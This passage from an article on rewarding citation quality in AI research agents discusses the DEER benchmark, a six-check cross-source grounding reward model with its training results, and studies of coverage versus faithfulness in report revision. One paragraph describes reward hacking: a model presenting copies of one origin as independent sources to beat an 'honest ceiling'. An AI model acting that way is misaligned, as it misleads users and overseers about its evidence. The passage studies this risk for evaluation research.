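But groundedness can be too strict. Suppose a report cites a study for the claim that LEDs would halve the lamps' electricity use, then adds, without repeating the citation, that the saving comes mostly from the LEDs' higher efficiency. The second sentence counts as unsupported even if the study supports it. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, handles this by having a language model find the earlier sentences that a claim depends on. A judge then checks whether the sources cited in those sentences support the claim. An agent rewarded this way would have less reason to repeat the same citation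 after every sentence.

### Three citations with one origin

A report with perfect citation scores can still have less support than it appears to. If three news sites repeat a manufacturer's press release about LED lamps, a report that cites all three seems well supported but has only one source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, looked for this problem in 256 responses from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant. All the responses had passed a check of their final answer, yet 33.2% cited several pages that didn't provide independent support. Another 12.5% overlooked a conflict between the retrieved sources. The data come from one mainly Chinese service, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere.

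Their reward model puts an answer through up to six checks, in this order:

1. The core claim cites a relevant page that exists.
2. At least two cited sources support it.
3. Those sources have independent origins.
4. If the retrieved sources conflict, the answer acknowledges it.
5. The answer doesn't overstate what the sources agree on or, if they conflict, it says which source claims what.
6. If the sources conflict, the answer weighs their authority, how recent they are and whether they are consistent.

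Checking stops at the first failure. The label y is the number of the failed check, or 7 if the answer passes them all, and the reward is (y − 1)/6. The answer with three copies of the press release fails the third check, so its reward is 2/6 ≈ 0.33.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to make these judgments. It gave the correct label for 83.9% of the 1,160 answers in their benchmark. They then used its score as the only reward to train Qwen3-8B for 200 steps. The search results were fixed, so the model learned only to write answers from them. A different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled answers to 512 questions before and after training:

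| First failed check | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2. Two supporting sources | 42 | 4 |
| 3. Independent origins | 123 | 172 |
| 4. Conflict acknowledged | 63 | 110 |
| 5. Agreement or conflict described properly | 53 | 123 |
| 6. Sources weighed | 20 | 33 |
| None | 25 | 50 |
| Mean label | 2.83 | 4.19 |

The reward clearly improved the trained model on this measure, but about two-thirds of the gain came from answers that now had a valid citation. Among answers that passed the first check, the mean label rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. The model mostly learned to cite and became somewhat better at handling several sources. Training with a less accurate reward model also helped, but the share of answers that passed the fourth check was about 10 percentage points lower.

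Zhao and colleagues check an answer against the retrieved pages, which may all be wrong. They don't claim that the answers became more accurate, and they recommend using the reward together with a check of the final answer.

The reward can also encourage a model to misrepresent its sources. When all the retrieved support has one origin, no honest answer can get past the third check. A model that can't search again can then earn more only by presenting copies as independent sources. The paper proposes looking for answers that score above this "honest ceiling", but reports no figures for that test.

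### Coverage and support in current systems

If good coverage usually came with good support, a developer could get away with rewarding only one of them. Benchmarks that score the two separately suggest otherwise. DEER sets 50 expert-written report tasks. Its score for request fulfilment is the closest to coverage, and its score for information integrity is based on checks of individual claims against the cited pages. For the eight systems with web search, the scores out of 10 were as follows ("search" means a model with a search tool, and "deep" means a research agent):

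| System | Request fulfilment | Information integrity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, search | 5.50 | 5.57 |
| OpenAI, deep | 4.79 | 6.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep | 4.66 | 5.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 4.57 | 6.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, deep | 4.51 | 5.96 |
| WebThinker | 4.38 | 6.09 |
| Qwen3-235B, deep | 4.22 | 6.44 |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 4.22 | 5.10 |

GPT-5.2 did best on fulfilment and second worst on integrity. The rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.1, so for these systems, how well an answer fulfils the request barely predicts how well its sources support it. GPT-5.2 without search had the highest fulfilment score of all, 5.54. Its integrity score was 2.11, but a low score is expected from a system that can't look up sources.

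Newer agents still leave out a lot. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on questions with about 300 criteria each, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 57% for overall coverage. A reward based only on support wouldn't help with this because, as Huang and colleagues point out, factuality checks can't penalise omissions. But their benchmark doesn't score whether the rest of the report is true.

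The study by Chen and colleagues measured what happened to coverage and citations when agents revised their own reports. In one experiment with 75 questions, simulated users pointed out one missing item in each report. The agent then revised the report from this feedback alone or from a detailed editing plan, or a separate language model with a search tool made the revision instead:

| Report | Coverage | Faithfulness | Groundedness |
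|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, first version | 50.0% | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Revised by the agent | 46.3% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Revised by the agent with a plan | 52.2% | 48.3% | 23.9% |
| Revised by the separate model | 55.1% | 44.2% | 28.3% |
| DR Tulu, first version | 50.1% | 68.7% | 53.2% |
| Revised by the agent | 50.7% | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| Revised by the agent with a plan | 53.5% | 70.0% | 54.1% |
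| Revised by the separate model | 55.9% | 60.3% | 41.9% |

For both agents, the separate model's revision had the best coverage and the worst faithfulness, so a coverage reward would favour the version with the least reliable citations. Coverage and faithfulness can improve together, though, since DR Tulu improved slightly on all three measures when it had a plan.

The most extreme case was Perplexity's research agent. Chen and colleagues simply asked it to reflect on its report and revise it. Depending on the question set, coverage fell by 5 to 7 points, but faithfulness fell by 56 to 67. In 68% of cases, the revised report had no citations.
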